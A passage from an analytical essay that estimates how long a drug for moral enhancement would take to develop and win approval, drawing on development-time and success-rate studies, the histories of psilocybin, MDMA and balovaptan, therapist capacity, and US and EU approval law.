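Paul and colleagues estimated how long each stage takes, averaging across all areas of medicine. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives their figures:

| Stage | Average duration |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years |
| Preclinical work | 1 year |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 years |
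| Total | 13.5 years, usually rounded to 14 |

People often say that a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 14 years from first idea to launch. *Repurposing Drugs via Network Analysis*, a review of psychiatric drug research, gives 13 to 15 years from initial discovery.

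A drug with enough safety data to begin at Phase 2 would still need 6.5 of the 13.5 years to reach approval. It would probably take longer than that, because more recent measurements of the human testing stages are longer.

All these estimates start with the search for a compound, so they leave out the earlier basic research on a drug's target, the molecule in the body that it acts on. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) covers 138 products that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. Research on a target tended to grow exponentially for about 25 years and then level off. The median time from the start of that growth to approval was 36 years. No product was approved before research on its target had levelled off, and companies that began human trials before that point took 11.5 years to finish development, compared with 8.5 years for those that began later.

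By this measure, the targets of most candidate moral enhancers are probably mature, since scientists have studied serotonin and oxytocin for decades. But hardly anyone has studied how acting on these targets changes a person's conduct over months or years. A developer who went ahead without that knowledge might well lose time in the same way.

### Human trials and review

The best-known figure for the human stages of drug development is a median of 8.3 years, from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers the 405 drugs with usable dates among the 440 innovative drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The period runs from the start of human testing, which the paper usually dates from the company's application to the FDA to run human trials, to FDA approval. The 8.3 years therefore include the FDA's review, so adding review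 time would count it twice.

*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) reports the time spent in trials separately from the time spent in review for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. It also distinguishes drugs that went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up the development of treatments for serious conditions from those that did not.

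| Group | Median years to filing | Median years to approval | Range for the middle half, to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, no expedited programme (144) | 7.2 | 8.3 | 6.5 to 11.4 |
| All drugs, at least one programme (196) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 to 9.0 |
| Neurology and psychiatry, no programme (30) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 6.9 to 11.2 |
| Neurology and psychiatry, at least one programme (16) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 8.3 |

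FDA review adds about a year. The agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, so speeding up this stage would save little time. But Brown and colleagues estimate that a drug that is not approved on the first attempt spends an extra 829 days, or about 2.3 years, under review.

The newest industry figure is higher, a median of 10 years for all of clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the 2025 figure may be partly a fluctuation. Companies took 16.3 months to recruit patients in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one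 trial and the next grew by three months.

*Accelerating Drug Development*, another IQVIA analysis, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, reports a median of only about eight years from the start of a drug's first Phase 1 trial to its first approval anywhere in the world. It covers drugs that first reached the market between 2020 and 2024. The paper notes that broader measures of a development programme may also include planning, start-up and close-out work. A sponsor starting now would have to do that work too, so I would be wary of any plan that allows less than eight years from Phase 1, and ten is more realistic.

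### Why drugs for the brain are slower

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development compared central nervous system (CNS) drugs with all other drugs that reached the US market from 1999 to 2013, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The CNS drugs spent an average of 12.8 months, or 18 per cent, longer in clinical development. That implies roughly seven years for CNS drugs and six for the rest.

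The extra time taken by neurology and psychiatry drugs looks smaller in the more recent data. Among drugs that used no expedited programme, they took about five months longer than the overall median. Among drugs that used one, the neurology and psychiatry drugs were faster, though there were only 16. Just 35 per cent of neurology and psychiatry drugs used an expedited programme, compared with 58 per cent of all drugs, which accounts for some of the delay.

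Much of the rest arises because it is hard to tell whether a psychiatric drug works. Cancer researchers can measure a tumour, but psychiatry has no validated biomarkers (physical measurements that reliably track an illness). *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* (Ahn-Horst, Turner and Kesselheim, 2025) examined the evidence for 16 drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2024. In 45 of the 46 pivotal trials (those the FDA considered essential to its decision), the main outcome was a score on a clinical rating scale.

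Such scores are noisy. Companies submitted 73 efficacy trials for the 16 drugs, and the FDA judged only 62 per cent of them positive. All 16 drugs were approved, so even a treatment good enough for approval can easily fail a trial. The antidepressant gepirone succeeded in 2 of 12 trials and reached the market after three rejections. A developer who gets a negative result has to work out whether the drug doesn't work or the trial failed to detect its effect, and running another trial takes time.

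A moral enhancer would need longer trials than most psychiatric drugs. The pivotal trials of psychiatric drugs had a median length of six weeks, which is long enough to see whether depression lifts but not whether someone has become a better person. The ReINVEST team followed each violent offender for a year. A developer who did the same would add nearly eleven months to each trial, plus the extra time needed to recruit a larger group.

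Drug designers also know less about what to target. As *Psychotropic Taxonomies* explains, the usual modern method is to identify a molecule that helps cause a disease and then make a compound that acts on it. Nobody understands any common psychiatric disorder well enough to do this. Researchers can show that a drug reaches its target in the brain and still find that it doesn't help the patient, and animal studies have not reliably identified new targets. Targets for altruism and fairness are unlikely to be easier to find, and it is hard to see how researchers could reliably test for a sense of justice in animals.

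### How many drugs fail

Over 93 per cent of potential psychiatric treatments that enter Phase 1 never reach approval, according to *Innovation in Psychiatric Drug Development* (Havlik, Isaac and colleagues, 2026). The paper takes this figure from *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021), which says that drugs for psychiatric diseases are the least likely of all to succeed.

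A larger and more recent dataset contradicts the second claim. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, where a programme is one drug tested for one condition. The likelihood of approval was 8.8 per cent in psychiatry, compared with 6.7 per cent overall, 5.3 per cent in neurology and 4.7 per cent in cancer. On these numbers, about 91 per cent of psychiatric programmes fail, which is a very high rate but slightly lower than the average.

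The older Tufts figures show a much wider gap, with 6.2 per cent of brain drugs and 13.3 per cent of others succeeding. Those drugs entered human testing between 1995 and 2007, when other fields were doing better. Chancellor reports that the overall likelihood of approval fell from 10.4 per cent in the 2014 edition of the same industry analysis to 9.6 per cent in the 2016 edition and 7.9 per cent in the 2021 edition. The fall may have stopped. Roland (2026) says in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were unchanged in 2025, apart from an early advantage for a small group of AI-enabled programmes.

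Chancellor also gives the share of programmes that pass each stage:

| Stage | Share that pass | Share of the original group still left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 13.2% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| Review | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Phase 2 is the biggest obstacle because it is usually where a company first learns whether the drug works. A repurposed drug that started at Phase 2 would have a 14 per cent chance of approval (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918), about twice the chance of one starting at Phase 1. Even this estimate may be too high, because companies increasingly use Phase 1 to look for early signs of benefit in patients and abandon drugs that show none. Propranolol has never had to pass such a test as a moral enhancer.

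Schuhmacher and colleagues put the likelihood of approval at 14.3 per cent for 18 leading pharmaceutical companies, ranging from 8 per cent at AbbVie to 23 per cent at Amgen. They count a drug as a success once the FDA approves it for any use. If a company tests a drug for five diseases and gets it approved for one, they count one success in one attempt, whereas Chancellor counts one in five. Chancellor's method suits a product that has to win approval as a moral enhancer. Schuhmacher's would be more relevant to an enhancer that reached the market as an antidepressant and then spread through off-label use.

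Both rates reflect commercial decisions as well as scientific failures. Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason companies stop developing a drug. A government or foundation that wanted a moral enhancer for the sake of human survival could ignore the market, which would improve the odds somewhat. I doubt this would matter much, because the developer would still have to find a drug that works.

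### Few psychiatric drugs are new in kind

Havlik and colleagues searched for every psychiatric drug that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2024, including existing drugs with a new psychiatric use, and found 22. Seven were first in their class, meaning they appeared to work in a new way or treated a condition in a way that had no precedent. Two improved on an existing class, and the other 13 joined one. The industry therefore produced a new kind of psychiatric drug about once every two years.

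Other specialties did better. Dermatology had 78 approvals between 2012 and 2022, and 46 per cent of its new drugs were first in their class. The share was 60 per cent for cancer drugs from 2006 to 2018.

Havlik and colleagues suggest that cheap older medicines are part of the reason, since a new antidepressant has to compete with them. A moral enhancer would have no such competition. But a lack of competition has not yet been enough to produce an FDA-approved drug for gambling disorder, where treatment, like moral enhancement, has to change what a person wants to do.

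Because there are few new kinds of drug, the 8.8 per cent psychiatric success rate probably overstates a moral enhancer's chances. Many psychiatric programmes copy a mechanism that has already worked, and these should succeed more often than programmes that try a new one. A moral enhancer would have no proven mechanism to copy, so 7 per cent seems a reasonable rough estimate, though it may be too high.

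### What the averages leave out

Nearly all measurements of development time come from drugs that reached approval, so they leave out the time spent on failed attempts before one succeeds. *Changing R&D models* gives an average of 6.4 years for drugs approved between 2005 and 2009, but a median of 9.1 years for projects that companies were still working on between 2008 and 2012, and treats this as a sign that development was slowing down. Some of the difference may exist only because the second group includes slow and doomed projects that would never appear in the first.

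If a sponsor tested candidates one at a time, starting each at Phase 1, it would wait an average of about 47 years for one approval, based on Paul and colleagues' durations and Chancellor's pass rates. About 14 candidates would fail for each one that succeeded, and the sponsor would spend an average of about 2.8 years on each failure before abandoning it. The successful drug would take another eight years (14 × 2.8 + 8 ≈ 47).

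A median is also a poor guide to a deadline, because half of the successful drugs take longer. The 16 psychiatric drugs that Ahn-Horst and colleagues examined spent between 2.3 and 17.7 years in clinical testing before their companies filed for approval. The median was 6.3 years, and a few very slow drugs raised the mean to 7.5. Five of the 16 took more than ten years, not including the review that followed.

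The fastest drugs on the list are more encouraging for moral enhancement. Several were new forms of medicines that doctors already used, such as a long-acting version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which took 3.9 years. This is some evidence that repurposing saves time, but its makers already knew that aripiprazole worked for schizophrenia, whereas no drug is known to improve moral conduct. Across all fields, Smith and colleagues call development times under five years exceptional, and the slowest quarter of drugs often took more than eleven or twelve years.

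A drug's chance of approval by a given deadline depends on both the failure rate and how long development takes. If 8.8 per cent of psychiatric candidates that enter Phase 1 reach approval, and half of those do so within 8.7 years, then about 4 in every 100 will have been approved by then.

### How many candidates it would take

The obvious answer to a high failure rate is to test many drugs at once. If each has a 7 per cent chance of approval, and the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another, the chance that all of *n* candidates fail is 0.93 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one approval is therefore

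**1 − 0.93ⁿ.**

With one candidate this is 7 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance,

**n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.93) ≈ 9.6,**

so the sponsor needs ten candidates, which give a chance of just under 52 per cent. The answer depends a good deal on the likelihood of approval and on how much certainty the sponsor wants.

| Likelihood of approval per candidate | Candidates for a 50% chance | Candidates for a 90% chance |
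|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (neurology) | 13 | 43 |
| 7% | 10 | 32 |
| 8.8% (psychiatry) | 8 | 25 |
| 14.1% (all fields, starting at Phase 2) | 5 | 16 |

These numbers are for approval at any time. If approval has to come within the median development time, each candidate's chance falls from 7 to 3.5 per cent, and the sponsor needs 20 candidates for an even chance of at least one approval.

Even more compounds would be needed at the stage before human trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that 20 per cent had led to human trials. Treating injuries is very different from changing moral motives, but at that rate, ten candidates for Phase 1 would require about 50 promising animal results.

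The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, but drugs that share a mechanism are not. If raising oxytocin does not make people behave better over the long term, ten drugs that raise it will all fail. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a given mechanism can improve moral conduct at all, and that if it can, each drug based on it has a 35 per cent chance of approval. Any single drug then has a 7 per cent chance (0.20 × 0.35), as before. However many drugs share the mechanism, the chance that at least one is approved cannot exceed 20 per cent. For ten drugs it is 0.20 × (1 − 0.65¹⁰), or just under 20 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if they were independent.

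On the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of drugs spread over three mechanisms would fall just short of a 50 per cent chance. The sponsor would need at least four mechanisms with four drugs each, or 16 drugs in all. The 20 per cent chance that a mechanism works is only an illustration, and the sponsor would need more mechanisms if the true chance is lower.

Apart from oxytocin, propranolol and brain stimulation, the realistic laboratory candidates all work largely through serotonin. Different serotonin drugs can have very different effects, but their chances of success are still related, so ten candidates do not give ten independent chances.

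Success with one drug can also help the next. Brown and colleagues cite Vertex, which developed one cystic fibrosis drug in under three years after taking more than five years for each of its earlier drugs for the disease. They credit experience and a clearer idea of what the regulator wanted, which would help a second moral enhancer more than the first.

All the candidates also depend on someone finding a measure of moral conduct that regulators will accept. If nobody does, they will all fail, however different their mechanisms are.

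## The development histories of psilocybin, MDMA and balovaptan

Psilocybin, MDMA and balovaptan are the nearest precedents for a moral enhancer, because their developers hoped to change how people feel or how they deal with others. The FDA has not approved any of them. Compass Pathways, which is developing psilocybin for depression, took a little over eight years to go from permission for its first trial in patients to a finished application. MDMA's sponsors have spent 25 years developing it and have been rejected once. Balovaptan, which the drug company Roche designed to improve social functioning in autism, failed after about seven years.

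### Psilocybin

The Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann isolated psilocybin from mushrooms in 1958, and psychiatrists experimented with it during the 1960s. In 1970 the US government put it in Schedule I, the most tightly restricted class of drugs, and research almost stopped. Interest revived in 2006, when Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin to 36 healthy volunteers. Many of them called the experience one of the most meaningful of their lives, and people who knew them noticed small improvements in their behaviour two months later.

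For the next decade, the research remained limited to small university trials. Two trials published in 2016 treated a total of 80 cancer patients for anxiety and depression. Another, at Imperial College London, treated 12 people with treatment-resistant depression, meaning that at least two other treatments had failed. These results were good enough to attract investors, and Compass was founded the same year.

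The FDA cleared Compass's Phase 2b trial (a larger Phase 2 trial that compares doses) in August 2018. Two months later it granted Breakthrough Therapy designation, which gives the developer of a promising treatment for a serious condition more guidance from the agency. Compass also ran a Phase 1 study in 89 healthy volunteers, but it didn't have to finish it before planning the trial in patients, because researchers had been giving people psilocybin for decades. The Phase 1 study found no lasting harm to thinking or emotional functioning, and no clear increase in empathy.

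In the Phase 2b trial, 233 people with treatment-resistant depression took a single dose of 25, 10 or 1 mg of psilocybin, with 1 mg as the control. Compass announced the results in November 2021. After three weeks, depression scores on a 60-point scale had fallen 6.6 points more in the 25 mg group than in the 1 mg group. The 10 mg dose was not clearly better than 1 mg.

Phase 3 began in January 2023. The first trial, COMP005, compared one 25 mg dose with a placebo in 258 people and reported its main result in June 2025. The second, COMP006, gave people two doses three weeks apart and reported early in 2026. It had nearly 600 participants (Pinching, 2026, *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*). In both trials, the advantage of 25 mg after six weeks was a little under 4 points. Psilocybin passed Phase 3, but with a smaller benefit than Phase 2b had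 suggested. A moral enhancer that only slightly changed behaviour in its early trials might fail Phase 3 if its effect shrank by a similar amount.

Compass released the six-month data from COMP006 in July 2026. By week 6, 39 per cent of those on 25 mg had improved by at least a quarter, and Kuntz (2026), in *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect*, reports that they kept that response through week 26. The comparable figure after the single dose in COMP005 was 25 per cent. An improvement of a quarter is a lenient standard, since psychiatrists usually require an improvement of half to count as a response. Still, six months of benefit from two doses is encouraging for anyone who hopes a few sessions could change a person's conduct for a long time.

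#### What remains before anyone can buy it

Compass completed its application on 9 November 2026 and expects to launch in the first half of 2027, according to *NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026). That now looks optimistic, because Compass had been counting on a priority voucher that was supposed to bring a review in one to two months, and the FDA has reportedly shelved the voucher programme. The FDA has until about 8 January 2027 (60 days from submission) to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It had not publicly confirmed acceptance when Psychiatric Times published *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) on 27 November.

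Without a voucher, Compass's review might take about as long as the one planned for MDMA. The FDA gave the MDMA application priority review and set a decision date exactly eight months after submission. The same interval would give Compass a decision on 9 July 2027, just after its launch window ends. A standard review would take until about November.

Even if the FDA approved psilocybin, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and individual states would have to move the approved product out of Schedule I before it could be sold, according to Psychiatric Times. Federal law generally gives the DEA 90 days to do this once the FDA has approved a drug and the health department has recommended a new schedule. Some states follow the federal decision automatically, but others must change their own rules. If the FDA approved psilocybin in July 2027 and the DEA took the full 90 days, sales would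 begin in October at the earliest.

Compass may not be first. The Usona Institute, a nonprofit in Wisconsin, is developing psilocybin for major depression, which affects many more patients than Compass's target condition. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported on 2 November that Usona had completed its application, though neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed this. Usona began Phase 3 in March 2024 (Parrish, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, 2026). If the report is right, Usona took two years and eight months from the start of Phase 3 to a finished application, compared with three years and ten months for Compass.

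### MDMA

The German company Merck first made MDMA in 1912. Some American therapists were using it with patients by the late 1970s, but the US government banned it in 1985. The following year, Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) to win FDA approval for MDMA as a medicine. Donors have given more than $150 million since then to advance psychedelic research, change drug policy and shape public attitudes, according to MAPS (2026). MAPS opened its FDA file for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 2001 and spent about fifteen years on Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials.

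When the FDA and the sponsor met in 2016 to discuss Phase 3, the FDA worried that participants would know whether they had taken MDMA. It suggested giving the control group a low dose of MDMA or niacin, a vitamin with noticeable physical effects. The FDA (2024) recounts in its briefing for outside advisers that the sponsor preferred an inert placebo and objected that low doses had made a few earlier participants more anxious. The agency said in March 2017 that it was still concerned, but it accepted the trial design in July and granted Breakthrough Therapy designation in August.

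The first Phase 3 trial of MDMA treated 91 people and finished in August 2020, and the second treated 104 and finished in November 2022. Each participant had three sessions of about eight hours on MDMA or placebo, with two staff present, and twelve sessions of talking therapy before, between and after them. Scores on an 80-point scale of PTSD symptoms fell by about 24 points on MDMA and by 14 or 15 on placebo, which is a large difference for a psychiatric drug.

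It is unclear how much of the improvement came from MDMA. In a survey after the second trial, about 90 per cent of those on MDMA and 75 per cent of those on placebo guessed correctly which they had taken. This could have made the drug look more effective than it was, since people who knew they had received MDMA might have improved because they expected to, and those who knew they had not might have done worse out of disappointment.

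In December 2023, the drug company that MAPS had set up, soon to be renamed Lykos Therapeutics, applied for approval of its MDMA treatment for PTSD. In June 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment worked and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, as Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024) reports. The FDA rejected the application on 8 August.

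#### Why the FDA said no

In its rejection letter, which it released a year later, the FDA (2025) gave three main reasons. One was that Lykos had trained its staff not to record "positive" effects such as euphoria as adverse events. The FDA wanted that information to assess the risk of abuse and how long patients stayed impaired. A developer of a moral enhancer could easily make the same mistake by treating a rush of warmth towards strangers only as a benefit, when the FDA might also want it recorded as a sign of abuse potential.

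The second reason was that Lykos had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond the end of the trials, eight weeks after the final dose. Its follow-up study consisted of a single visit between six months and more than two years later. Only some of the original participants took part, and many had tried other treatments in the meantime. The FDA expects a treatment for a chronic condition to have a lasting effect, and told Lykos to check participants at least once a month in any new trial. It would presumably also expect a lasting effect from a drug meant to improve someone's character.

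The third was that about 40 per cent of the participants had taken MDMA before, roughly twice the rate among Americans with serious mental illness. Previous users are more likely to recognise the drug and to expect it to help. A trial of a moral enhancer would have a similar problem, because the volunteers would probably already care about being good and believe that a drug could help.

The letter also recommended finding out how much the therapy contributed, perhaps by including a group that received none. The same question would arise for any enhancer that its makers combined with moral education. To separate the drug's effect from that of the teaching, they would need four groups (drug and teaching, drug alone, teaching alone, and neither) and therefore many more participants.

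Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* argues that the rejection resulted from poor trial design and does not show that psychedelics are incompatible with the FDA's process. The FDA had identified many of the flaws in advance and offered solutions. The argument is mostly persuasive, and Compass used a low-dose control in COMP006. But a low dose cannot fully prevent participants from guessing which dose they received, since someone who takes 1 mg of psilocybin and sees nothing unusual for six hours will probably realize it was the low one. This problem is greatest for drugs with obvious effects. Volunteers are much less likely to notice oxytocin or propranolol, but the evidence that either drug improves people is also weaker.

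If participants knew which drug they had taken, it would matter a great deal in a trial whose main outcome was a questionnaire about their own kindness, but less in one that measured conduct through court records, as ReINVEST did.

#### Where MDMA stands now

A week after the rejection, Lykos announced it was cutting 75 per cent of its workforce, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Lykos Therapeutics Restructures to Focus on Resubmission of NDA for PTSD Treatment* (2024). The company later changed its name to Resilient Pharmaceuticals. Derman's *Q3 2026 Recap* (2026) lists the company's resubmission of the application among the summer's main psychiatric news.

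MAPS says that the new application does not include another Phase 3 trial, although the FDA had advised that running one would be the most efficient way to answer its objections. Resilient is therefore asking the agency to reach a different conclusion from largely the same trials. The FDA normally aims to decide on a major resubmission within six months, so a decision would be due in early 2027 if it accepted this one as complete. A second rejection would probably force Resilient to run another Phase 3 trial, and the last two took more than five years from the FDA's agreement on their design.

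### Balovaptan

Balovaptan faced no legal ban, and its developer, Roche, was not short of money. The company designed it to block one of the receptors for vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin that influences bonding and aggression in animals. No drug has FDA approval for the social difficulties of autism, and Roche hoped balovaptan would be the first. Much as the maker of a moral enhancer would, Roche had to show that a daily tablet changed how people dealt with others in ordinary life.

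The first large trial, VANILLA, began in 2013 and gave 223 autistic men one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. Balovaptan made no difference at any dose to the main outcome, a questionnaire about social behaviour that someone close to each man filled in. However, the men on the two higher doses did better on a secondary measure, an interview about how well a person communicates, socialises and copes with daily life.

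Based on that secondary result, the FDA granted balovaptan Breakthrough Therapy designation in January 2018, and Roche made the interview's communication and socialising scores the main outcome of its later trials. One of these, which had begun in late 2016, treated more than 300 children and adolescents for 24 weeks and found no benefit. The Phase 3 trial in adults began in August 2018 and enrolled 322 people. Roche stopped it in 2020 after an interim analysis found it was very unlikely to succeed. Scores had improved by about 3 points on balovaptan and 5 on placebo.

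The ReINVEST team's finding on domestic violence is promising in the same way as the interview result in VANILLA. When a trial measures many things, one of them may well improve by chance, and a developer who has spent years on the drug has a strong motive to believe the result. The temptation to do so would be stronger with moral conduct, because there are many ways to measure it and no agreement on which is best. A sponsor could find that a drug had no effect on honesty but seemed to increase generosity, and then spend several more years testing it before learning that it affected neither.

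Both groups in the adult trial improved, as both groups in ReINVEST had, so a trial without a placebo group would have made balovaptan look mildly effective.

### Where the years went

The table counts from the start of each sponsor's formal development programme, leaving out earlier academic work.

| Step | Psilocybin (Compass) | MDMA (MAPS, then Lykos and Resilient) | Balovaptan (Roche) |
|---|---|---|---|
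| Up to the end of Phase 2 in adults | 3.3 years (August 2018 to November 2021) | About 15 years (2001 to 2016) | About 5 years, including the wait for Phase 3 (2013 to 2018) |
| Preparing and running Phase 3 | 4.7 years (to July 2026) | About 6 years (to November 2022) | About 2 years (stopped in 2020) |
| Completing the application | 4 months (to November 2026) | 13 months (to December 2023) | None |
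| Review | Not yet decided | 8 months, ending in rejection; resubmitted two years later | None |
| Total so far | 8.3 years | About 25 years | About 7 years |

The delays to psilocybin and MDMA came from obtaining permission and money, recruiting patients, and showing that the drugs did some good, not from chemistry. Chemists had isolated psilocybin 60 years before the FDA cleared Compass's trial, and MDMA was almost 90 years old when MAPS opened its file. Finding a promising molecule for moral enhancement would therefore leave most of the work undone, even if the molecule were already a common medicine.

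Future sponsors could avoid some of these delays. A sponsor working with propranolol would not face Schedule I restrictions, and a government could fund the trials without waiting for donations. Later sponsors of psychedelics also have better guidance. FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2026) shows that the agency issued draft guidance on these trials only in June 2023, after both MDMA trials had finished, and the final version in July 2026.

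Compass is therefore the fairest model for a determined sponsor with a known drug. It had a Breakthrough designation and a large body of earlier research, but still took about three years longer to file than the 5.2-year median that Wong and colleagues found for neurology and psychiatry drugs in an expedited programme. A sponsor that started developing a moral enhancer in December 2026 and kept to Compass's pace would file with the FDA in early 2035. If the priority review took as long as MDMA's, approval would come near the end of that year. Usona's faster Phase 3 suggests that a sponsor might save about a year.

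Even this is optimistic for a moral enhancer, because Compass could measure depression with a scale that psychiatrists have used since 1979, whereas there is no accepted measure of moral conduct yet.

### How many people could be treated after approval

Unlike a drug that people take at home, psilocybin cannot spread as fast as doctors prescribe it, because a trained person has to stay with the patient for the six to eight hours its effects last. An investigator in both Phase 3 trials told Kuntz that the striking responses he saw depended on psychotherapy and a trained therapist's supervision.

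Suppose that a course consists of two dosing sessions, as in COMP006, and that each occupies one therapist for a working day. Allow one more day in total for preparing the patient and talking afterwards. The course then takes 3 staff-days. If *T* therapists each work *D* days a year and every course takes *s* staff-days, the number of people they can treat in a year is

**T × D ÷ s.**

A therapist who works 220 days a year and only delivers this treatment can treat about 73 people a year, at three days per course. If a second member of staff has to attend the dosing sessions, the course takes five staff-days and the number falls to 44. MDMA would take even more staff time, because its three eight-hour sessions with two staff add up to 48 hours, or six working days, not counting the twelve therapy sessions.

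The table applies the formula to two possible aims, treating 5,000 people with influence over advanced AI and treating 1 per cent of American adults (about 2.7 million people). In the last row, one therapist watches three patients at once. Regulators might not allow this, though in Compass's Phase 1 study several volunteers took psilocybin at the same time, each with their own therapist.

| Staff at each dosing session | People treated per staff member each year | Staff needed to treat 5,000 people in a year | Staff needed to treat 1% of US adults in a year |
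|---|---|---|---|
| One per patient | 73 | About 70 | About 37,000 |
| Two per patient | 44 | About 115 | About 61,000 |
| One for every three patients | 132 | About 40 | About 20,000 |

A therapist who watches three patients at once does not treat three times as many people, because each patient still needs a day of preparation and follow-up. Training more therapists would help, but slowly. If 1,000 therapists were ready at launch and their number doubled every year, they would treat about 513,000 people in the first three years, or 0.2 per cent of American adults.

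Treatment rooms are also limited. Compass hopes to follow the strategy Johnson & Johnson used to sell Spravato, a ketamine-based nasal spray for depression (Bell, 2026, *How J&J paved the way for Compass’ coming psychedelic drug launch*). Clinics already have rooms where patients take Spravato and stay for at least two hours. A room that could take four Spravato patients in an eight-hour day could take only one psilocybin patient. Even Spravato has had problems with cost and access because patients must be monitored (Law, 2026, *Psychedelics as a Catalyst for Change*).

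People seeking moral improvement would also compete with patients for therapists. Nearly three million Americans have treatment-resistant depression, and 1,000 therapists would take about 38 years to give each of them a single course. Clinics would have good reason to treat these patients first.

These figures assume that each person needs only one course. If the moral effect wore off after six months, each therapist could keep only about 37 people enhanced at a time, and the number of enhanced people would stop growing once the number of therapists stopped growing. A daily tablet would avoid the staffing problem, but most of the men in ReINVEST stopped taking their tablets.

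A programme for the whole population would therefore take many years to have much effect, however quickly the FDA approved the drug. However, about 70 therapists could treat 5,000 influential people in a year. It would be harder to persuade the heads of AI companies and the officials who regulate them to spend two days on a hallucinogen that might make them more moral.

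## Approval for people who are not ill, and the faster routes

The developers of psilocybin, MDMA and balovaptan all had an illness to treat, but the developer of a moral enhancer for healthy people would not. This is an obstacle because US rules require a prescription drug's label to name a disease or condition. The most likely way around it is to win approval for a disorder that involves aggression and let doctors prescribe the drug more widely. Several routes speed up approval, but most shorten the FDA's review, which usually takes about a year, and do little to shorten the trials, which take much longer.

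### What the law requires

The FDA must refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims when used as the label directs. GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines this as evidence from well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, but the law allows it to accept one if other evidence confirms the result.

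The maker also has to show that the drug is safe. Since every drug can do harm, this means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023).

European law is similar. Under Article 26 of the EU's medicines directive, regulators must refuse a medicine if its balance of risks and benefits is unfavourable or if the applicant has not given enough evidence that it works. In a 2026 text revising the EU's medicines rules, the Council of the European Union calls a favourable balance of benefits and risks a fundamental principle. A sponsor would save little time by applying in Europe first. According to EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess an application, and the European Commission then has 67 days to decide. Together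 that is about nine months, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

### No recognised condition

A moral enhancer would count as a drug in the United States, because the legal definition includes any product other than food that its maker intends to affect the functions of the body. But the label must also name the use. In its draft guidance *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), the FDA explains that the use must be the treatment, prevention, mitigation, cure or diagnosis of "a recognized disease or condition", or the relief of its symptoms. Doctors should easily recognise the term. Doctors don't diagnose ordinary selfishness, or a tendency to care more about relatives than about strangers.

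The FDA can approve drugs for people who are not ill. It approves contraceptives for healthy women, and in 2002 it approved Botox for frown lines. *Smart Policy*, an IEET essay on improving people's thinking with drugs, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that a licensing system built for disease has "no room for enhancing medicine". A sponsor can also ask the agency to waive a labelling requirement, and federal regulations allow some flexibility about the kind of study that must support each use. But the FDA cannot waive the statute, so the sponsor would still need substantial evidence that the drug made people more moral, and would first have to agree with the agency on what counts as more moral.

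The makers of the drug flibanserin, like those of a moral enhancer, wanted to change what people want. The FDA rejected it twice before approving it in 2015 for women with low sexual desire. This was already a recognised diagnosis, but it requires the lack of desire to cause distress or difficulty in relationships, and selfish people are seldom distressed by their selfishness. Psychiatrists could in principle recognise a disorder of deficient altruism, but they would have to define it, show that different doctors diagnosed it in the same people, and persuade their colleagues that it was an illness. This would probably take years, and the definition would have to cover a large part of the population to be of much use to Persson and Savulescu.

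In Europe, a moral enhancer might not qualify as a medicine. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a substance which alters the body's functions without benefiting human health is not a "medicinal product". The case, summarised in *Synthetic Marijuana Not a "Medicinal Product"* (2017), concerned harmful products that people took only to become intoxicated. A moral enhancer differs enough from those products that the ruling does not settle whether it would qualify. But if it mainly benefited people other than the user, its maker would have to explain whose health it improved.

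### Why healthy users need larger safety studies

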